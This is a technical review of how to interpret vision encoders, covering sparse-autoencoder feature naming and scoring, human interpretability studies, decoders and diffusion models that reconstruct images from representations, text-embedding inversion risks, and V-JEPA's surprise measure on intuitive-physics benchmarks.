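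Manual inspection of the flagged features revealed more than 220 failures. They came from words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), printed words in the image, and objects that often appear with the class. Longer captions helped most with printed words, and larger CLIP models made fewer errors of all kinds.

Many of these failures depend on the text encoder, so DINOv3 could not have them. But the method also works with the output of a linear classifier in place of a caption, so it can be used on any encoder. Dreyer and colleagues did this with a CLIP model for skin images and a classifier that separates melanoma from other lesions. Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" had names referring to red or pink shades. When the researchers added red to the photographs, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy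 on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. A second classifier, trained with random changes along the direction of the red feature, lost only about 5 points on melanomas.

The colour test makes this case convincing. The label "shades of red" came from a model that might have been wrong, but adding red to the photographs tests the label without using that model.

### Checking that a name fits

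Most names never get such a test. Researchers more often show people the top-activating images and ask whether the name describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six images to explain why this isn't enough: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed name | Share of active images that fit the name (recall) | Share of images fitting the name that are active (precision) | Jaccard index |
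|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that fires on pets, looking only at active images measures recall, which is the same for "pet" and "animal". Precision is the same for "dog", "cat" and "pet". The Jaccard index is highest for "pet" because it penalizes names that are too broad or too narrow.

The researchers turned this into two tests for any scoring method. One deletes half of a correct name's labels, making the name too narrow, and the other adds wrong labels, making it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. Of 18 methods, only correlation, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both. The researchers also say the crowdsourced ratings in the original CLIP-Dissect paper roughly measure recall, so those ratings could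 have missed names that were too broad.

Testing a name on a few top-activating images and a few random ones, a common shortcut, also failed. For example, if 100 of 10,000 photographs show pets and another 100 show other animals, the top images for a feature that responds to pets all fit both "pet" and "animal". Five random images would expose the difference only if at least one showed an animal that isn't a pet, which has about a 5 per cent chance of happening.

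An analyst should therefore deliberately include near misses, such as bears and flamingos for a "pet" feature. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise choosing a name on one set of images and testing it on another.

### Scoring names with a language model

Chiaburu and colleagues rated their 27 SAEs with the vision autointerpretability score, which automates both naming and testing. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA, describe every square. A language model, Gemma, proposes a concept from the captions and activations for five of the feature's ten top images. Gemma then uses the concept and the captions to predict the activation in each square of the other five top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

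Shuffling the captions lowered one SAE's average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions contain. The evidence that the score reflects human understanding is weaker. In a survey, 16 people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the correlation between their scores and Gemma's was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Most participants could name both features, so the survey doesn't show whether the score would be low for a feature that people find meaningless.

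A low score can also have other causes. The captioning prompt asks for textures, shapes and colours in a close-up, which suits a feature for stripes better than one for musical instruments. Each square covers a dozen or more of the encoder's patches, so the captions miss fine detail. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions discard visual information and that it is unclear how much of a low score is due to the SAE. High scores may mislead too, because the score uses the mixture of top and random images that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test.

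The standard measures of SAE quality did not track this score, and they mostly did not agree with each other either. This disagreement does not show which measure is right. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of these went in the expected direction, with sparser SAEs having dictionary directions closer to real representations. Sparser SAEs also had directions that overlapped more, although under the linear representation hypothesis sparse features should come with nearly perpendicular directions. However, the correlations with sparsity mostly compare three designs, because the 27 SAEs were of only three types and SAEs of the same type had nearly the same sparsity.

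### Matching features to annotated concepts

Human annotations provide a firmer standard where they exist. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as belly colour and pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the image vectors of CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for features that were active exactly when an attribute was present.

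An SAE may divide one attribute among several features, so the matching algorithm can use a small group of features. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images that feature covers, and looks for another that matches the rest. It stops when the F1 score no longer improves. Suppose ten birds have striped bellies. One feature is active on six of them and on no other bird, for an F1 score of 0.75. Another is active on the remaining four and on one bird without stripes. If a bird counts as striped when either feature is active, the pair scores 0.95. Groups matched the annotations better than single features did for every type of SAE tested.

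A match can still come from a confound, such as a habitat that striped birds share. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one. They discarded failed edits. Their score is the average change in the features matched to the new attribute minus the average change in those matched to the old one. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40 per cent of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 30 per cent, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

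The two tests sometimes led to opposite conclusions about dictionary size. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the edit score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that fits an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, though this may not apply to dictionaries trained on hundreds of millions of patch tokens. Every SAE also scored well below a linear probe trained on the same attributes, so the SAEs had isolated only part of the available information.

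They also checked their measures on an SAE with random weights and on random activations. Both of their own scores dropped clearly. A popular monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are, barely changed. Another measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. These results support Chiaburu and colleagues' doubts about standard measures and give a much clearer criterion for when a measure fails. However, the control applies to the SAE and not to the encoder, so showing that DINOv2's training produced the matches would also require training an SAE on an untrained DINOv2.

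### What people can locate and describe

Annotations cover only concepts that somebody listed in advance, so they can't show whether people understand the remaining features. The usual experiment shows a participant some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this design. If all the weak examples show corn, a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

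To measure the effect, a control experiment replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. An earlier study had ranked the ResNet as more interpretable, with a score of 83 per cent against 80 for the transformer. Subtracting the control results reverses that ranking, since the transformer's score is about 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet's is about 23.

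Their own study, from May 2026, avoids the two-choice format and compares six vision transformers. The small ViT-S and the mid-sized ViT-B were trained on labelled categories. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were general-purpose "foundation models" of the same size as ViT-B. The researchers took features from SAEs on each model's last layer. They picked 559 ImageNet photographs from a wide range of categories, and for each one chose the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier on the encoder. This gave 1,677 trials per model and about 6,000 different features across the six models.

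Participants saw nine top-activating photographs for a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the attention checks.

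To score a click, let $p$ be the share of the new photograph's heatmap that lies below the value at the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share that lies below the heatmap's average. The localizability score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average is at percentile 0.6, a click at percentile 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875, and a click at percentile 0.3 scores 0.25.

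Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but this is only approximate. Someone who clicked at random would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.45 in this example and 0.35 for a more concentrated heatmap with $p_\mu = 0.8$. The error works against models with concentrated features, so it can't explain why they did well. People also tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and the selected features matter for classifying that object. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would give a more realistic baseline.

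The written descriptions get two scores. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the top images, with a chance level of about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives each model's median localizability, plausibility and agreement, along with average confidence on a five-point scale.

| Model | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
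|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on the first three measures. Training with text did not determine localizability, since CLIP scored almost the same as DINOv3, and SigLIP almost the same as DINOv2. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest localizability and agreement. An analyst who feels sure of what a DINOv2 feature means should therefore still test that interpretation.

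The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. The main scores use RISE, a random-masking method similar to RELAX. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2, while ViT-S fell below all three to 69.2. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, but its lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP remained large. The instability of SAE features mattered less. Keeping only the features that reappeared in a second SAE changed no model's score by more than 3.3 points.

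Across the six models, none of the three interpretability scores correlated significantly with accuracy on ImageNet, segmentation or the grouping of patches into objects. All three correlated with locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image (0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement). They also correlated, at about 0.85 on the main dataset, with how well the model matched people's judgments of broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. They had no clear relationship with how well it matched people's judgments of fine differences, such as those between two kinds of butterfly.

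Each of these correlations is based on six points, and the researchers tested more than two dozen of them. The correlation for locality is the most believable because it is strong on all three measures and has an obvious explanation. A feature confined to a bird's beak is easier to point to and describe than one spread over half the scene. Colin and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 did better than DINOv2 because its training explicitly promotes local features. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and confirming it would require an experiment that changed only this part of the training.

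The comparison may also favour the models trained with labels. The researchers chose features for their importance in recognising ImageNet categories, which are close to the labels used to train ViT-S and ViT-B. The models might rank differently on features for depth or motion. The study covers only the last layer of each encoder and includes no JEPA, so whether people can understand the features of V-JEPA 2 remains untested.

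## Training a decoder after the fact

A name such as "shades of red" describes a feature, but some of what an encoder stores, such as the exact pose of a bird, is easier to show. To get pictures from a frozen encoder, an analyst needs a way to turn its vectors back into images. The analyst can search for an image whose vector matches, train a decoder that returns a single image for each vector, or train one that returns many. The picture always depends on the search or decoder as well as on the encoder.

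### Searching for a matching image

Feature inversion needs no trained decoder. Given a vector $h$, or a whole layer of vectors, it looks for the image

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \|f(x) - h\|^2$$

The analyst starts with random pixels, runs them through the encoder, adjusts each pixel to bring the output closer to $h$, and repeats this thousands of times. Many images can have nearly the same vector, so the search may end at one covered in fine speckle that no photograph would contain.

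Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, reduced the speckle with Deep Image Prior, a method that adjusts the weights of an untrained image-producing network instead of adjusting pixels. The network's structure favours smooth pictures. They avoided pretrained image generators, which could have introduced biases from their training data.

They used this method to test how much damage a representation can take. They added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and tried to recover the originals. They measured the damage as $c$, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original features and the noisy ones:

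$$c \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/v}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $v$ is the variance of the features themselves. At $c = 0.7$, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. Even so, images recovered from the lower layers of VGG19, an older convolutional network, still had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the originals. The largest $c$ that allowed this was 0.81 at the first layer, 0.73 at the fifth and 0.11 at the thirteenth. DINOv2's lower and middle layers were also tolerant. With CLIP, the search often returned a single flat colour, which says more about the search than about CLIP.

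Redundancy explains much of this. VGG19's first layer computes 64 numbers for every pixel, which has only three colour values, so independent noise largely averages out. The image prior also helps. When Onoo and colleagues removed the network and added noise directly to the pixels, Deep Image Prior alone tolerated a $c$ of 0.32.

A clear picture therefore doesn't show that the encoder would ever produce the vector behind it, which matters when an analyst edits a vector before decoding it. The result also applies only to random noise, and a change of the same size in a well-chosen direction could produce a very different image.

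### Decoders that return one image

A trained decoder replaces the search with a single pass. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov et al., 2025) trained a small transformer $R$ on 115,000 photographs to minimise $\|x - R(f(x))\|^2$. When the vector $f(x)$ doesn't determine a detail, the decoder minimises this loss by averaging the possibilities. If a ball is equally likely to be red or blue, the decoder should make it purple. Blur and muddy colours therefore suggest that the vector lacks information, although the decoder may also cause them.

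Allakhverdov and colleagues used reconstruction to compare SigLIP with SigLIP 2. Both models output 768 numbers for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, exactly as many as the patch has colour values, so both outputs are large enough to hold the image. They scored each reconstruction by passing it and the original through another encoder and comparing the two vectors. SigLIP 2 scored higher at all four image sizes they tested.

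They attribute the difference to training objectives. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions, match its own outputs across views and predict masked content. That is plausible, but the training data also differed, with SigLIP trained on English data and SigLIP 2 on multilingual data. The score depends more on recognisable content than on exact pixels. As with a probe, it measures how much this particular decoder could extract.

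The same decoder can show what an edit to the vectors does. The researchers swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and looked for one matrix $Q$ that turns each original patch token $f_i$ into the corresponding token $f_i^*$ of the swapped photograph:

$$\min_Q \sum_i \|Q f_i - f_i^*\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad Q^\top Q = I$$

The condition on the right restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections. Applying $Q$ to the tokens of new photographs and then decoding them gave pictures with red and blue exchanged. These were almost identical to the pictures the decoder produced from photographs whose red and blue pixel values had been swapped before encoding.

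Swapping the channels twice restores the photograph, so applying $Q$ twice should change nothing. This requires every eigenvalue of $Q$ to be 1 or −1. The researchers also fitted a linear map without this constraint, and its eigenvalues still clustered around 1 and −1. This is better evidence than the constrained fit, which has the property built in. It suggests that the swap leaves some directions unchanged and reverses others, in the same way for every patch. An analyst could test most of this without a decoder, by measuring how close $Qf_i$ comes to $f_i^*$ on new photographs, but the decoder shows what the remaining error looks like.

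Another linear map, from the tokens of grey photographs to those of their colour versions, produced believable colours for skin, grass and sky. But the decoder might be supplying the colour itself, for example by adding green to anything with the texture of grass. A simple test is to decode the grey tokens without the map. If the picture stays grey, the map must be responsible for the colour.

### Sharper pictures and the registers

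Newer decoders avoid blur by training for realism as well as accuracy. A representation autoencoder (RAE) combines a frozen encoder with a large transformer decoder. *RAE-AR* (2026) gives the decoder's loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{L1}(\hat{x}, x) + \omega_L\, \text{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x) + \omega_G \lambda\, \text{GAN}(\hat{x}, x)$$

The first term is the average pixel difference. LPIPS compares the two images using features from another network. The GAN term penalises images that a separate network, trained at the same time, can distinguish from real photographs. The other symbols are weights.

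*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports reconstructions at least as good as those of SD-VAE, an autoencoder built for image generation. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that frozen encoders contain low-level detail and reports better results from combining their last several layers.

Papers in this field usually report rFID, which compares reconstructions with originals as two whole collections and doesn't check whether each picture matches its own original. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, also report peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares each picture with its original pixel by pixel. Decoding the patch tokens of a mid-sized DINOv3 gave an rFID of 0.47, which is very good, and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical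 error of about 10 per cent of the full brightness range. The pictures look like real photographs, but many pixels are noticeably wrong.

Drexlin and colleagues mainly tested whether DINOv3's four registers help the decoder. Adding them to its input reduced squared pixel error by about 3 per cent. In a separate test with DINOv2, a decoder that received only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout. They also kept a photograph's patch tokens fixed and replaced its registers with those from a recoloured copy, which shifted the output towards the new colours. This agrees with Fel and colleagues, who found features for lighting and style in DINOv2's registers. These results don't show that the patch tokens lack this information, and Drexlin and colleagues claim only that the registers make it easier to use.

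### Many images from one vector

A decoder that returns one image can't show which other images would fit the vector equally well. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, therefore trained diffusion models, which can draw many images from one vector. Their method is called RCDM, for representation-conditioned diffusion model. In training, the program adds noise $\epsilon$ to a photograph $x$, and a network $\epsilon_\phi$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the photograph's vector $h = f(x)$:

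$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\, \|\epsilon_\phi(x_t, t, h) - \epsilon\|^2$$

Training the decoder takes no labels. Afterwards, the analyst fixes the vector $h$ and generates several samples, each from different random noise. The rule for reading them is that $h$ contains whatever stays the same across the samples and lacks whatever varies. If a dog keeps its pose in every sample but the sofa behind it changes, $h$ contains the pose but not the sofa.

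For a property that an analyst can measure, such as the width $a$ of the main object, the rule has a numerical version:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(a \mid h)]}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

If the variance of $a$ is 100 across all photographs but averages 10 among samples that share a vector, the score is 0.9. With a perfect decoder, this score would equal the $R^2$ of the best possible probe for $a$. The same samples can therefore replace many probes, including probes for properties that nobody thought to label. Bordes and colleagues mostly judged their samples by eye.

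Researchers studied ResNet-50 networks trained with DINO, SimCLR, VICReg, Barlow Twins or labels, and trained a separate diffusion model for each kind of vector. Samples generated from the self-supervised encoders' vectors kept the animal's pose and size and much of the background. The background varied much more in samples generated from the vectors of the encoder trained on labels.

Samples from the projector's output also varied far more than samples from the encoder's own output, which the paper calls the backbone. Linear classifiers were also less accurate on the projector's output. Across four self-supervised models, ImageNet accuracy was 69.1 to 74.8 per cent before the projector and 61.2 to 64.9 per cent after it, with drops of 7.9 to 10.1 points for individual models.

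The most important finding is that the encoder's backbone preserves some changes to an image that the projector mostly discards. Bordes and colleagues zoomed, shifted and recoloured photographs, then decoded the new vectors. Samples from the backbone reflected changes in object size and background colours, and the switch from colour to grey, but not vertical shifts. Samples from the projector mostly did not reflect the changes. Researchers had often assumed that cropping and recolouring do not affect the encoder's output, because self-supervised training rewards matching outputs for different views of an image.

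This makes sense, because the loss acts only on the projector's output. The projectors weren't all alike, though. DINO's kept object size, SimCLR's kept some of the background, and Barlow Twins' large projector was much like its backbone but less sensitive to colour.

The researchers also used the samples to diagnose a failed VICReg model, which they had trained with cropping as the only change between views. A linear classifier on this model reached 95 per cent accuracy on its training images but only about 20 per cent on new ones. Samples decoded from a photograph of a guitar had the right colours but no guitar. Two crops of a photograph usually share their colours, so the network could match them without learning shapes. Models trained with the normal VICReg method also learned colour and texture first. After one epoch, a parrot's vector produced vehicles in parrot colours, and accurate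 shapes appeared only later.

The I-JEPA paper applied RCDM to the model's predictor. It averaged the predictor's output vectors for a hidden block of the image, trained a diffusion decoder on such averages and drew several samples for each block. When the hidden block covered a bird's back or the top of a car, the samples agreed on the object part and its pose but differed in fine detail and background. The predictor therefore seems to capture the block's general content without specifying the rest. However, averaging discards some information about where things are, so it may cause part of the variation. The evidence also consists only of example pictures, with no score.

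### When the decoder supplies the details

The main objection to all these methods is that a decoder trained on photographs learns what photographs usually contain, and may use this to fill in details the vector leaves out. If a vector encodes only "swan", and 90 per cent of the swans in the decoder's training set are on water, about nine in ten samples will show water. An analyst who follows the constant-or-varying rule would then wrongly conclude that the vector encodes water.

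Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity know well that a decoder can fill in details missing from its input. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) warns against treating a realistic picture as an accurate one. *BrainBits* (2024) found that the methods it tested used relatively little of the brain recordings and that many details could come from the image generator. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes how the output becomes a typical picture of the inferred category as the signal weakens, yet looks just as convincing. An encoder's vectors don't have the measurement noise of a brain scan, but a decoder can also fill in what they leave out.

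The opposite error is also possible, because a decoder may ignore information that the vector contains. RCDM first compresses the encoder's 2,048 numbers to 512, which may discard some details. Several checks help separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's.

One way to check a decoder is to re-encode its samples. Bordes and colleagues passed their samples back through the encoder and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how close their vectors were to each sample's. The original photograph's average rank was 1.00 for DINO, 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for the network trained with labels. The 5.65 needn't mean that network's decoder was worse, since the network gives photographs of the same class similar vectors and a small error can change the ranking.

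Re-encoding is most useful for properties that vary between samples. If two samples have the same vector but different backgrounds, the vector can't distinguish those backgrounds, even if the decoder is flawed. In practice, the vectors match only approximately, and the small remaining difference could still encode the background. An analyst should compare that difference with how far the vector moves when only the background changes in a real photograph.

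Re-encoding proves little about properties that stay constant. If the decoder produces only swans on water, they may all return the right vector, but a swan on grass might return it too. The analyst can test this directly by editing the photograph to put the swan on grass and checking whether the vector changes. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) does something similar for the task of sharpening low-resolution images. One edit changed buildings from good to bad condition and left the low-resolution input almost unchanged, so no decoder could recover the condition from that input alone. Removing a group of houses clearly changed the input, so a decoder that fits the input can be trusted on whether the houses are there.

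Decoding unusual inputs helps show whether a detail came from the vector or the decoder. If a photograph of a swan on a carpet comes back with the carpet, the decoder is unlikely to have added it from what it learned in training. Failure is harder to interpret. RCDM trained on ImageNet had trouble reproducing the flat, coloured label maps of the Cityscapes street dataset. A second RCDM, trained on such maps with the same DINO encoder, reproduced them almost exactly, so the vectors had contained the information.

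The Cityscapes experiment shows why it's worth comparing several decoders before concluding that something is missing. Decoders with different training data and losses are less likely to add the same false detail, although any decoders trained on photographs share some biases. Deep Image Prior has no training data, but its pictures were poorer. With RCDM, Bordes and colleagues could see that the label-trained network ignored the background, which was harder to judge from the Deep Image Prior pictures.

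**Decoding an untrained encoder** shows how much of the result does not depend on the encoder's training, as the same control does for probes. The analyst should train a new decoder for the untrained network, because the old one was not trained on vectors like these. Bordes and colleagues included an untrained ResNet-50 in comparisons that used photographs of a dog and of the Earth. A score over many images would be a stronger control.

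Two more controls come from the brain studies. The first gives the decoder vectors from unrelated images, to measure how well it scores using only general patterns it learned in training. The second applies to methods that first predict an encoder's features from something else, such as brain activity. It gives the generator the true features, to show the best score the method could reach.

### Decoding an edited feature

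A decoder can also help interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The images that activate a feature most strongly often share several properties, such as a pale tail and a bird in flight. *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026) describes reconstructive SAE intervention, which changes the strength of one feature and decodes the result.

The researchers trained SAEs on the patch tokens that enter the last layer of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. If $z$ is a feature's activation on a patch and $w$ is its direction, they replace the patch's vector $h$ with

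$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z\, w$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, and $\gamma = 4$ makes the feature four times as strong, which adds $30w$ to the vector if $z = 10$. Starting from the original $h$ instead of the SAE's reconstruction avoids introducing the SAE's other errors.

They edit only the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited tokens pass through the last layer of the encoder, and a pretrained RAE decoder turns them into an image. In one example, the top-activating images had not made clear whether a feature represented the colour of a bird's tail or the bird's pose. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter without changing the pose.

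To test whether such pictures help, the researchers chose 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and dataset. For each feature, they selected five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but differed strongly in that feature. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, predicted which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. The table shows its percentage accuracy with different kinds of evidence. Random guessing would score 50%. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds, and Cars contains photographs of cars.

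| Dataset and encoder | Top images | Top images and edits | Top and low-activation images | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
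| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding edits to the top images raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.8 points on birds and by 0.5 to 1.0 points on cars. On ImageNet with DINOv3, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, the largest change from edits in the table. The researchers note that ImageNet's broader categories make its photographs easier to tell apart, which could explain a smaller gain but not a loss.

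Images with low activation helped more than edits in all eight rows, and they need no decoder. An analyst should therefore collect these images first and use edits for questions the images leave unanswered. Edits still seem to add information, because adding them raised accuracy in seven of the eight rows even when the model already had both kinds of image. The gains are small, though, and a language model made all the judgments, so people might benefit more or less.

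The paper also re-encodes its pictures. The chosen patch feature changed in the intended direction in only 64.4 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, the picture isn't a reliable guide to the feature's meaning and is best discarded. The mismatch could arise in the SAE, the encoder's last layer or the decoder.

CLS features need an extra step because the RAE decoder accepts only patch tokens. The researchers calculate how a small change to each patch token would affect the chosen CLS feature. They then find the patch features that are active in the image and influence the CLS feature, and edit the patches along a combination of those features' directions. After re-encoding, the CLS feature had moved in the intended direction in 87.0 per cent of cases.

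A simpler method moves the patch tokens along the gradient, the direction that raises the CLS feature fastest. At the higher of two strengths, it raised the feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but after decoding and re-encoding the change was −18.5. The combination of 256 patch features raised it by only 99.8 inside the encoder, but 33.9 of that remained after re-encoding. The gradient edit probably pushed the tokens far from those the decoder was trained on. A large response inside an encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that any image can produce it.

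### Recovering text from embeddings

Text encoders have the same kind of output, and search services often store embeddings of private documents. Early attacks recovered a text's words but not their order, as *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts. Later methods reconstruct whole sentences. Vec2Text, for example, guesses a text, embeds the guess, uses the difference from the target embedding to correct the guess, and repeats.

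In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing. A language model's tendency to produce common phrasing may help with predictable text, but it can hardly explain so many exact matches. The rates come from one attack on short texts, so they are weak evidence about long documents.

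Companies therefore can't treat embeddings as anonymous. Elaasar and Lopes recommend assessing the risk of inversion and controlling access to stored embeddings. Adding noise to the vectors weakens standard attacks, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes attacks designed for noisy embeddings. Onoo and colleagues recovered text almost perfectly from heavily disturbed lower layers of BERT, an older language model. Those layers hold a separate vector for every token, which makes them far more redundant than a single stored embedding, so noise may protect the embedding better.

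## Using prediction error and derivatives in place of an output

Probes, vocabularies and decoders add a second model to the analysis, and that model's errors can be mistaken for properties of the encoder. Some measurements avoid this because they need only the trained model. A JEPA has a predictor, so an analyst can compare each predicted representation with the actual one. An analyst can also compute the derivatives of any encoder, which are the rates at which its output changes with its input.

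### Surprise in V-JEPA

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by comparing how long they look at an ordinary event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using pairs of videos designed to match except for one physically impossible event.

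A short window, usually of 16 frames, slides along each video. The encoder $f$ processes the first $C$ frames of the window, and the predictor $p$ predicts the representations of the $M$ frames that follow. A second encoder $g$, the moving-average copy from training, computes the actual ones. The error at time $t$ is

$$S_t = \big\| p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \big\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and only $g$'s vectors for the last $M$ frames count. Researchers call this error surprise, although it is just a distance. Garrido and colleagues averaged it over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average. Guessing would be right half the time.

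V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more physical properties, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAE v2, tested in the same way on its pixel predictions, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that can process video but are now well behind current models, when asked which video was impossible.

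The scores varied by property. On GRASP, five smaller V-JEPA models averaged 98.1 per cent for support (an object pushed off a platform should fall), compared with 58.4 per cent for twenty untrained networks. For gravity, the averages were 74.9 and 55.3 per cent. Training did not significantly improve scores for colour constancy, solidity or collisions.

Surprise distinguishes impossible videos from possible ones much more reliably when the videos are compared in pairs. For object permanence in IntPhys, the impossible video's average surprise was only 0.008 higher, on a base of about 0.56, while the standard deviation among possible videos was 0.016. On the private IntPhys test set, the impossible video had the lower average surprise in just 0.3 per cent of permanence pairs. Among unpaired videos, an impossible video scored below a possible one 38 per cent of the time. Using each video's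 maximum surprise reduced this error rate to 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for people.

These accuracies are also best cases, because on GRASP and InfLevel-lab the researchers chose, for each property, the context length $C$ that scored highest on the test videos. With one fixed length, V-JEPA did somewhat worse but stayed above chance.

### Harder videos

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic benchmark, with longer occlusions and, in many scenes, a moving camera. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in it, and either changes course or carries straight on. The ball should change course if the brick is there and carry straight on if it isn't, so each outcome is possible in one video and impossible in another. A model therefore can't succeed just because one outcome is unusual.

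| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Its own representations | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Its own representations | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAE v2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos | Codes from an autoencoder | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

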